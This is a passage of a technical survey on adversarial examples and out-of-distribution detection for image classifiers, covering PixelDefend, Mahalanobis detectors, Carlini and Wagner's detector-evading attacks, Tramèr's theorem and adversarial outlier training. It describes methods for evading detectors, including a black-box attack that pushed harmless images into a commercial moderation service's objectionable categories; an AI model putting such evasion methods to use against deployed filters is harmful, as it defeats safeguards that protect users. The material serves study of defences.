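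### Low probability under a generative model

To test images one at a time, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

They then ranked each new image against the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1) / (N + 1). A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of the training images are at least as improbable as the new one.

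For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues changed pixels by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to the perturbed images than to clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. The shift was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM and its multi-step version. It was smaller but still noticeable for DeepFool and for an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, both of which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

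This is good evidence that many adversarial examples are improbable arrangements of pixels. It is weaker evidence that their improbability fools the classifier, because random changes of the same size also made images improbable, yet the network classified 87% of those images correctly, compared with 92% of clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues later tested PixelCNN++ on house numbers and showed that low probability under such a model does not identify OOD inputs in general. These models are sensitive to fine-grained noise but can fail to flag images of a completely different subject.

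Song and colleagues also built a defence, PixelDefend, on the idea. It moves each pixel, within a fixed range, towards its most likely value under PixelCNN, then passes the cleaned image to the classifier. Combined with adversarial training on FGSM examples, PixelDefend reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest of their fixed attacks at a budget of 8 levels. The best defence without PixelDefend reached 32%. They also tried to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together, but the attack failed because the gradients vanished. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this by substituting an approximate gradient, and defeated PixelDefend.

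### One distance for both kinds of input

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) was the most direct attempt to treat the two problems as one. It came from the group that had trained a GAN to make outliers, and it proposed a detector of both kinds of input for already trained classifiers. The detector measures how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, the space of numbers that a layer inside the network computes from an image.

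Let f(x) be the output of the last layer before the logits. For each class c, the method computes the average μ_c of f over the training images of that class. It also computes a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The detection score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

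M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations where the training data varies little. If the features are independent, the squared distance is the sum of (deviation / standard deviation)² over all features. A deviation of 0.2 then adds 100 to the sum in a feature with standard deviation 0.02, but only 0.04 in a feature with standard deviation 1.

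Unlike softmax confidence, this score falls as features move away from every class, so a threshold on it encloses the classes. Lee and colleagues justified the choice with the known result that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. A softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, but in practice, assigning each image to the class whose average features were nearest was about as accurate as the original classifier.

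Two refinements improve the Mahalanobis score M(x). The first moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the score, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x)), which better separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. The second takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights learned from examples of both kinds. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the outliers, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 67.5% for softmax confidence, 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 3.6% with both refinements.

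The same detector caught adversarial examples. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC was:

| Attack | Weights tuned on the same attack | Weights tuned on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multi-step FGSM | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 95.8% | 93.9% |

Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on FGSM examples alone and tested it on ordinary outliers, a more direct test of whether the two kinds of input are alike. Compared with tuning on images from the same source as the test outliers, this raised FPR95 for the CIFAR-10 classifier only from 2.9% to 4.5% on shrunken ImageNet photographs. On house numbers, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2% for the same classifier and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adversarial examples and outliers therefore produced similar signals in some cases and quite different ones in others.

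All of these attacks targeted the classifier, and none tried to keep the Mahalanobis distance small. By 2018 there was already good reason to think this omission mattered.

### Attacks that target the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its parameters. Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target class t:

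minimize over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( [largest logit other than z_t] − z_t , −κ )

The first term keeps x′ close to the original image. The second term falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, and stops falling once it leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms.

An outlier class needs no special treatment in this attack, because it is just one more class whose logit has to stay below the target's. When the detector is a separate network D, which is positive for inputs it flags, Carlini and Wagner added an artificial logit to the classifier's own:

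z_(K+1) = (D(x) + 1) · [largest of z₁ to z_K]

If the classifier's largest logit is positive, the artificial logit exceeds it exactly when the detector flags the input. An attack that makes the target class's logit the largest of all K + 1 therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

The table shows results for four of the ten detectors. Distances are averages over the whole image, and fooling an undefended MNIST network took a distance of 2.05.

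| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, detecting 70% means flagging 40% of clean images | Always succeeds on MNIST, at a distance of 2.26 |
| MMD test | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer's features | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, at a distance of 3.81 |
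| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random | Detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, at a distance of 3.68 on MNIST |

Of the ten detectors, five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacks evaded all ten with changes people could not see.

Two of the findings count against the outlier view. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density in feature space than the images they came from, so by that measure they were more typical. The other finding concerned a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel based on principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most. Adversarial digits stood out in the last components, but Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of MNIST images, which are almost always black in real digits and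 faintly grey in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Success on MNIST alone is poor evidence for a method based on departures from ordinary data, because such a method can easily detect a peculiarity of one dataset instead.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The ten failures show that success in detecting existing attacks is little evidence of success against new ones, though they do not prove that no such property exists. Grosse and colleagues conceded in a later version of their paper that optimization-based attacks defeat their method, though such attacks need more computation. Lee and colleagues' detector came out later, and its good scores have the same weakness, because an attacker could add the Mahalanobis distance to the function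 that the attack minimizes.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, which gave a general reason to doubt that new detectors would be robust.

Here, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for an image x of class y if it assigns x to class y and, for every altered image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects the image. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector cannot pass by rejecting everything. Tramèr proved that a detector that fails this test on some share of images can be converted into a classifier that fails at distance ε/2 on at most the same share.

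Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, no more than ε/2 away. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a class, the classifier repeats it. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that point's class. Whenever the detector is robust at ε for x, the answer is correct:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the class must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
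2. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.
3. Any point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so the detector's answer for it must also be y.

The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the point halfway along is within ε/2 of both ends. The classifier gives that point the class y, so the detector rejects the altered image if the classifier gives it any other class.

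The classifier in the theorem has to find an accepted point within a given distance. For a neural network, this is an optimization problem with no known efficient solution, so the theorem does not yield a usable classifier. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a fast robust detector exists while every equally robust classifier is slow. Tramèr considered this unlikely to help in practice, because the construction uses no extra training data and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but fails on new ones. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on experience and does not follow from the theorem.

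Its main use is to check published results. Tramèr converted the claims of 14 detectors into the robust classifiers they implied, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known in 2021. Grosse and colleagues' results on MNIST implied at least 98% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, where the best classifier reached 94%. Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Either these detectors amounted to an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or stronger attacks would defeat them. The second explanation is much more likely, because most of the evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

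Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 was correct on 39% of images at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255.

The theorem concerns altered versions of ID inputs. It does not imply that a digit classifier will have trouble rejecting a photograph of a shoe. Ordinary outliers may therefore be easy to detect even where adversarial examples are not, which separates the two problems that Lee and colleagues had tried to solve together.

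### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial perturbations often consist of patterns that do predict the class but that people don't notice. Earlier work on detection had treated the perturbations as foreign to the data.

They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

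average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features, because they raise accuracy.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They took each image, chose a target class t, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as t, and labelled the result t. A picture of a dog might thus carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with their true labels:

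| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible content of the images is unrelated to the labels, yet the network learned to classify clean photographs. In the last row, the visible content is misleading, because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on what dogs look like will get clean dogs wrong. The network trained on these images still scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the small perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class. This result is more convincing than the one with random targets, where a small amount of robust information can leak into the perturbations.

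This explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. It also helps explain why detectors fail. If the perturbation consists of ordinary evidence for another class, the network's internal features may look like those of a typical member of that class.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not transfer between networks and cannot teach a new network anything useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, called these adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points, then scored each perturbation by how much it changed the average output of the four. A score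 of 1 means the outputs for the clean and perturbed images differ as much as those for clean images from the two classes involved, which suggests that the perturbation uses features of the data. If the score is near 0, the perturbation barely affects the other networks, which suggests a flaw specific to the attacked network.

The balance depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1:

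| Largest change to any pixel | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network at 8/255, the perturbation budget most common in CIFAR-10 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues' account explains almost every successful attack. At 1/255, most successful attacks exploit blind spots. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of attack, and the measure relies on the assumption that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same features.

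Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment. With random targets, training on ordinary perturbed images gave 62.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training on images perturbed without affecting the other networks gave 11.3%, close to guessing.

The two kinds also differ in how easy they are to undo. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images, as they had during training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer returned to their true class. A detector that checks whether the predicted class stays the same under small random changes should therefore catch many blind-spot attacks and miss those that use real features. This may be why the randomized detector did best in Carlini and Wagner's tests. They observed that attacking it was about as hard as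 finding a perturbation that transfers to other networks, so it probably forced the attacker to rely on features of the data.

### Confidence that fades with the size of the change

Adversarial training keeps the original label however large the perturbation is within the budget, while Grosse and colleagues moved every adversarial example into the outlier class. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, found a middle course. They let the training target fade from the correct class to a uniform distribution as the perturbation δ grows:

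target = λ · [100% on the correct class] + (1 − λ) · [1/K on each class]

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With no perturbation, λ is 1 and the target is the ordinary label. At the full budget ε, λ is 0 and the target is the same uniform distribution that outlier exposure uses for outliers. The exponent ρ sets how fast the target changes from one to the other. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the correct class has a target of 41.4% at a tenth of the budget and 10.1% at half the budget, barely more than any other class.

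The attack used in training also differs from the usual one. It searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. In use, the system rejects any input with low softmax confidence, so only a confident mistake would get past it.

The method is meant to help against attacks that were not included in training. Ordinary adversarial training gives the network no guidance on perturbations larger than those it was trained on. A network that has learned to become less confident as the input moves away from an image may also have low confidence at larger distances. Stutz and colleagues trained only on perturbations that limited how much any pixel could change, and reported better robustness to larger perturbations and to perturbations measured in other ways.

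Tramèr's theorem still applies, because it covers any system that can reject inputs. If confidence-calibrated training did produce a robust detector at 8/255, a slow search could turn that detector into a robust classifier at 4/255. The method's advantage would have to be wider coverage or less computation, since the option to reject can at most double the distance at which a system is robust.

### How out-of-distribution detectors respond

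One practical way to test whether adversarial examples are outliers is to run out-of-distribution detectors on them. Chen and colleagues did this in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) with images perturbed by only 1/255, and the detectors classified most of them as in-distribution. The detectors evidently do not respond to whatever makes such small perturbations effective. The images could still be atypical of the data, because a detector can miss genuine outliers.

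Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, examined 16 post-hoc detectors from the OpenOOD suite, whose standard tests contain no adversarial examples. They rated none fully robust to attacks on the underlying classifier, and only two partly robust. Those two, Lee and colleagues' detector and a later variant, both use the Mahalanobis distance. Feature-space distance thus picks up signs of an attack that softmax confidence and energy miss, at least when the attacker does not try to hide them.

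Lorenz and colleagues also found the field's terms ambiguous. "Adversarially robust" can describe a detector that flags altered ID images, which is the sense they study, or one that keeps rejecting OOD inputs after an attacker has altered them. Like Yang and colleagues, they place adversarial examples under covariate shift, but they propose an added condition that an adversarial example must shift the classifier's attention while keeping the meaning of the image. They measure attention with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. The same image could therefore meet the definition for one classifier and not for another, which is consistent with the fact that an image is adversarial only with respect to some classifier.

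Lorenz and colleagues also disagree with Carlini and Wagner about what to demand of a detector. They recommend that every new OOD detector be tested on a standard set of adversarial examples, so that its limits are known. Resistance to adaptive attacks is the last level of their roadmap, but they do not regard it as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. This is reasonable for a system that mainly receives unfamiliar but benign inputs, though it would not be enough for a malware filter, because attackers can study the filter.

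### What is a matter of fact and what is a matter of definition

An adversarial example is in-distribution under the semantic definition, regardless of experimental results. Under the density definition, whether it is out-of-distribution depends on how probable the altered image is, and the outlier view and the non-robust feature view can both be true of the same image.

In a small example based on the kind of Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, each image has just two features, shape and a faint texture. Texture averages +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Shape averages +m in A and −m in B, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change a feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse the texture but makes little difference to the shape. Texture is therefore a non-robust feature and shape a robust one.

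The attacker takes a typical image of class A and changes its texture from +0.1 to −0.1. The image's squared Mahalanobis distance to class A is now (0.2 / 0.02)² = 100, and its squared distance to class B is (2m)². A detector that accepts 95% of clean images has a threshold of about 6.

| | Shapes very different (m = 3) | Shapes overlap (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to A | 100 | 100 |
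| Squared distance to B | 36 | 4 |
| Nearest class | B | B |
| Detector | Rejects | Accepts |

In both columns the classifier makes the same mistake because it relies on a texture that does predict the class. The altered image is an outlier only in the first column, because hardly any real images combine the shape of A with the texture of B. In the second column it resembles a slightly unusual member of B. A perturbation can therefore use real features even when the altered image is not ID, so showing that the image is improbable does not refute the account based on features.

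Density also depends on whether it is measured over pixels or features. PixelCNN assigned adversarial CIFAR-10 images lower probability than clean ones based on their pixels, while Carlini and Wagner found most of their adversarial images more typical than the originals in feature space. Both results can hold because a network can map an unusual arrangement of pixels to ordinary features. It is still unknown whether any practical measure of density stays low for every successful perturbation when the attacker is trying to raise it. The record of broken detectors and Tramèr's theorem suggest that finding such a measure would be about as hard as building a robust classifier.

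Even a perfect measure would not determine what the system should do with an altered image. A postal sorting machine should probably read a smudged or altered 7 as a 7, while a bank might prefer to send the same digit on a cheque to a clerk. Whoever trains the classifier has to choose in advance, because every perturbed image in the training set needs a target.

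## Perturbing outliers during training, 2018 to 2021

An altered outlier is a simpler case than an altered digit, because a digit classifier should reject a photograph of a shoe whether or not someone has changed its pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2014 that training a network to reject noise was not enough, because a single gradient step on the noise could make the network accept it again. From 2018, researchers adapted adversarial training to this problem by perturbing the outliers they trained on.

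### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) began *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* with a proof that a very common type of network must be overconfident on some outliers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary convolutional or pooling layers is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

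The theorem concerns what happens when someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α. For almost every x, the softmax confidence in some class approaches 100%, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. The proof has four steps:

1. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
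2. In that last region, the logit of class i is α · (wᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where wᵢ holds the weights for class i and aᵢ is a constant.
3. Let k be the class with the largest wₖ · x. Its lead over any other class i is α · (wₖ · x − wᵢ · x) + (aₖ − aᵢ), which grows without limit as α grows.
4. The confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes), which therefore approaches 1.

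Suppose the two logits in the last region are 2α and 1.5α + 4. The second class leads until the two tie at α = 8. At α = 20 the first class leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%.

The condition about identical weights is mild, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to train a network to violate it. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only makes the effect appear at more distant inputs. The theorem does not determine how the energy changes, because the gap between the largest logit and the others can grow even while every logit falls. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network's probabilities approach 1/K for each of the K classes as an input moves away from all the training points.

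The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have limits, which prevent indefinite scaling. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect by multiplying random noise images by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α ranged from 1.5 for an MNIST network to 28.1 for a house-number network. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers moved them back into it, ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

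### Low confidence on noise and around it

Hein and colleagues then compared two ways of training a network to be unsure about noise. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), penalizes the largest class probability on each noise image z:

minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · average over noise images z of [ max over classes k of log p(k | z) ]

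The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The method is similar to outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues developed at the same time, but it uses noise instead of collected photographs. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it does not require guessing which outliers the network will receive.

The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), penalizes the worst point near each noise image:

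minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · average over noise images z of [ max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of ( max over classes k of log p(k | u) ) ]

Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had uniformly random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. With λ = 1, noise made up half of each training batch. For ACET, they ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.0075, just enough to reach the perturbation limit of ε = 0.3.

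The perturbation budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 experiments. It would be too large for photographs, because it can hide or alter the object, but noise is so far from any real image that it still looks like noise after the perturbation.

The table gives the average confidence on three kinds of input. To make the "adversarial noise", the researchers perturbed noise within the same budget to raise the classifier's confidence, using 200 PGD steps instead of 40. To make the adversarial examples, they altered test images with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

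| ID data | Training | Test error | Noise | Adversarial noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.51% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| | CEDA | 0.74% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 98.7% |
| | ACET | 0.66% | 10.0% | 16.2% | 85.4% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 3.53% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | CEDA | 3.50% | 10.0% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| | ACET | 3.52% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 36.9% |
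| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.87% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | CEDA | 8.87% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| | ACET | 8.44% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 31.97% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| | CEDA | 32.74% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| | ACET | 32.24% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 86.3% |

CEDA reduced confidence on clean noise to the minimum, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. But on every dataset except MNIST, the attack restored nearly all the confidence. ACET kept confidence on adversarial noise close to the minimum, with little or no loss of accuracy.

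ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although the networks had never trained on any. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on these examples fell from 100% to 63.3%, but using confidence to tell them from clean images worked little better than chance, with an AUROC of 51.2%. The adversarial examples had probably split into two groups, some with very low confidence and the rest with higher confidence than most clean images.

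Training on noise did little to improve detection of the photographs most similar to the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ACET raised the AUROC for house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images stayed at about 85%. For photographs of classrooms, it fell slightly, from 87.2% to 85.8%.

The low confidence on adversarial noise also does not prove that confidence is low on all nearby inputs. On CIFAR-100, the attack either raised the confidence to 100% or did not change it at all. Where a network's output is completely flat, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, so it can miss a nearby input with high confidence. Later researchers looked for guarantees for this reason.

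ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them too. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test, the networks still reached 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor α rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. After the researchers returned the pixels to the valid range, 3.4% of images had confidence above 95% on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with none on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 50.2% on house numbers.

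### Why confident points remain beside each outlier

The linear classifier from the start of the report shows why CEDA fails. Training on a noise image can bring the logit gap at that image to 0 and the confidence to 50%, which minimizes the CEDA penalty. The penalty does not depend on how steeply the gap changes around the image, so an attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.1 in the right direction can still raise the confidence to almost 100%.

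Adding more noise images nearby would hardly help. If the trainer randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, fewer than one in 10²⁴ attempts will shift the gap by 3, which is enough for 95.3% confidence. Every outlier has points close to it where the network is confident, but random sampling almost never finds them, so training almost never penalizes the network for them.

ACET uses the gradient to find high-confidence inputs near a noise image. In the linear example, the largest gap between the class scores within a budget of ε is the gap at the noise image plus ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, so lowering that maximum means shrinking the weight differences. To keep confidence below 55% everywhere within a budget of 0.1, the average absolute difference would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.0026.

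A linear classifier with such small weights could hardly separate its classes, because it has the same slope everywhere. A ReLU network can have a different slope in each region, so it can be flat around noise and steep between real classes. The flatness may not extend to other kinds of outliers, though. If all the training outliers are noise, ACET does not directly train the network to be flat around photographs of shoes.

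### Perturbed photographs against classifiers and detectors

Adversarial training on ID images has the same limitation, since it flattens the network's output only around those images. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested attacks that start from outliers instead. They took outliers from several sources and used PGD to push each one into a randomly chosen target class.

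The table shows how often the attack reached its target. Two of the three classifiers had ordinary adversarial training, and the third had a provable limit on its errors around in-distribution images. VOC12 is another collection of photographs.

| Starting images | CIFAR-10, adversarial training, budget 8/255 | MNIST, adversarial training, budget 0.3 | MNIST, provable defence, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
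| The classifier's own test images | 22.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% | 97.2% | 72.1% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 99.3% | 68.7% |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 100% | 79.0% |

The provable defence's guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of in-distribution images, so successful attacks from outliers do not violate it. Some outliers were poor starting points. Attacks from MNIST digits reached the target class in the CIFAR-10 classifier only 5.1% of the time, less often than attacks from CIFAR-10 test images.

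Part of the difference between ID images and outliers comes from the classifier's confidence before the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 93% on clean test images but only 52% on clean noise, so an attack on noise had less confidence to overcome. Success also depended on the target class. When Sehwag and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, attacks succeeded only 7.1% of the time on noise and 5.1% on test images. An attacker can therefore often move an outlier into a chosen class, but the high success rates do not extend to every class.

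An attacker who only wants the system to accept an outlier can target whichever class is easiest. Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with random target classes. One was ODIN, a post-hoc detector that divides the logits by a large constant and shifts each input slightly to raise confidence before scoring it. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered outliers in every collection. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of the altered photographs and digits, and with 16/255 it missed at least 97.4%. It caught nearly all of the altered noise with one network but almost none with another.

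The second detector was the classifier that Lee and colleagues had trained on GAN images in 2017. It missed between 45.4% and 47.5% of altered photographs at 16/255. Even an unlimited perturbation did not bring the figure close to 100%, which is suspicious because such a perturbation could turn the outlier into a real CIFAR-10 image. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information, so the detector's true robustness was probably lower than measured.

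Two further tests involved systems outside the laboratory. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, offered a service that flags objectionable pictures. Sehwag and colleagues could see only its outputs, so they estimated the gradients from repeated queries. They altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, and got the service to place each one in all four of its objectionable categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs", after about 3,000 queries on average. They also printed custom signs that a traffic-sign classifier classified as the intended road sign 95.2% of the time.

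As a first defence, they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an extra "background" class for outliers and trained it adversarially on both in-distribution images and outliers. Training with 5,000 ImageNet photographs reduced the success rate of altered ImageNet photographs from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training with 5,000 VOC12 photographs reduced it to 15.8%, so training on one collection gave some protection against outliers from another. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one collection of outliers and 3.1 points with all four.

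In these figures, an attack succeeds only if the outlier is assigned to the class the attacker chose. An outlier accepted as any other class counts as a failed attack, even though it got past the detector. Sehwag and colleagues regarded robustness against all possible outliers as the main unsolved problem.

### Perturbing both kinds of input

ACET perturbs only outliers. The attacks in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* perturb both outliers and ID images, which makes detection much harder. In the linear example, an attacker who can alter only the ID image must change each pixel by 0.038 to give it the same confidence as the outlier. If the attacker can alter both images, a change of 0.019 per pixel is enough.

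The attack starts from a random perturbation and takes ten gradient steps, which push the classifier's output towards equal class probabilities for an in-distribution image and towards high confidence for an outlier. A perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough to raise outlier exposure's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.5% to almost 100%.

The defence, adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure (ALOE), combines ordinary adversarial training with a perturbed version of outlier exposure:

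minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(y | x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of H(U; p(· | x′ + δ)) ]

H is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution U, as in outlier exposure, and λ is 0.5. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD alters each ID image to make its correct class less probable.
2. PGD alters each outlier to move its probabilities away from the uniform distribution, so that it looks familiar.
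3. The network updates its parameters to restore the correct class on the altered ID images and uniform predictions on the altered outliers.

ALOE perturbs ID images slightly differently in training than in the test. The training perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class, which can make an image look unfamiliar but can also produce a confident wrong prediction that a detector would accept. ALOE therefore trains the classifier to keep its prediction on perturbed images and improves the detector only indirectly.

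The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also used. At a budget of 1/255, training used only two PGD steps. The table gives CIFAR-10 results averaged over six collections of test outliers, with softmax confidence as the detection score. In the "attacked" columns, the attacker alters both the ID images and the outliers.

| Training | FPR95, clean | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
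|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7% | 100.0% | 10.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.5% | 100.0% | 25.1% |
| Perturbed ID images, no outliers | 67.0% | 98.4% | 66.7% |
| Perturbed ID images, clean outliers | 10.5% | 88.9% | 78.4% |
| ALOE | 5.5% | 54.0% | 91.3% |

Perturbing the outliers as well as the ID images helped a lot, but the detector still accepted more than half of the attacked outliers. Scoring the images with ODIN instead of plain softmax confidence reduced that share to 41.6%.

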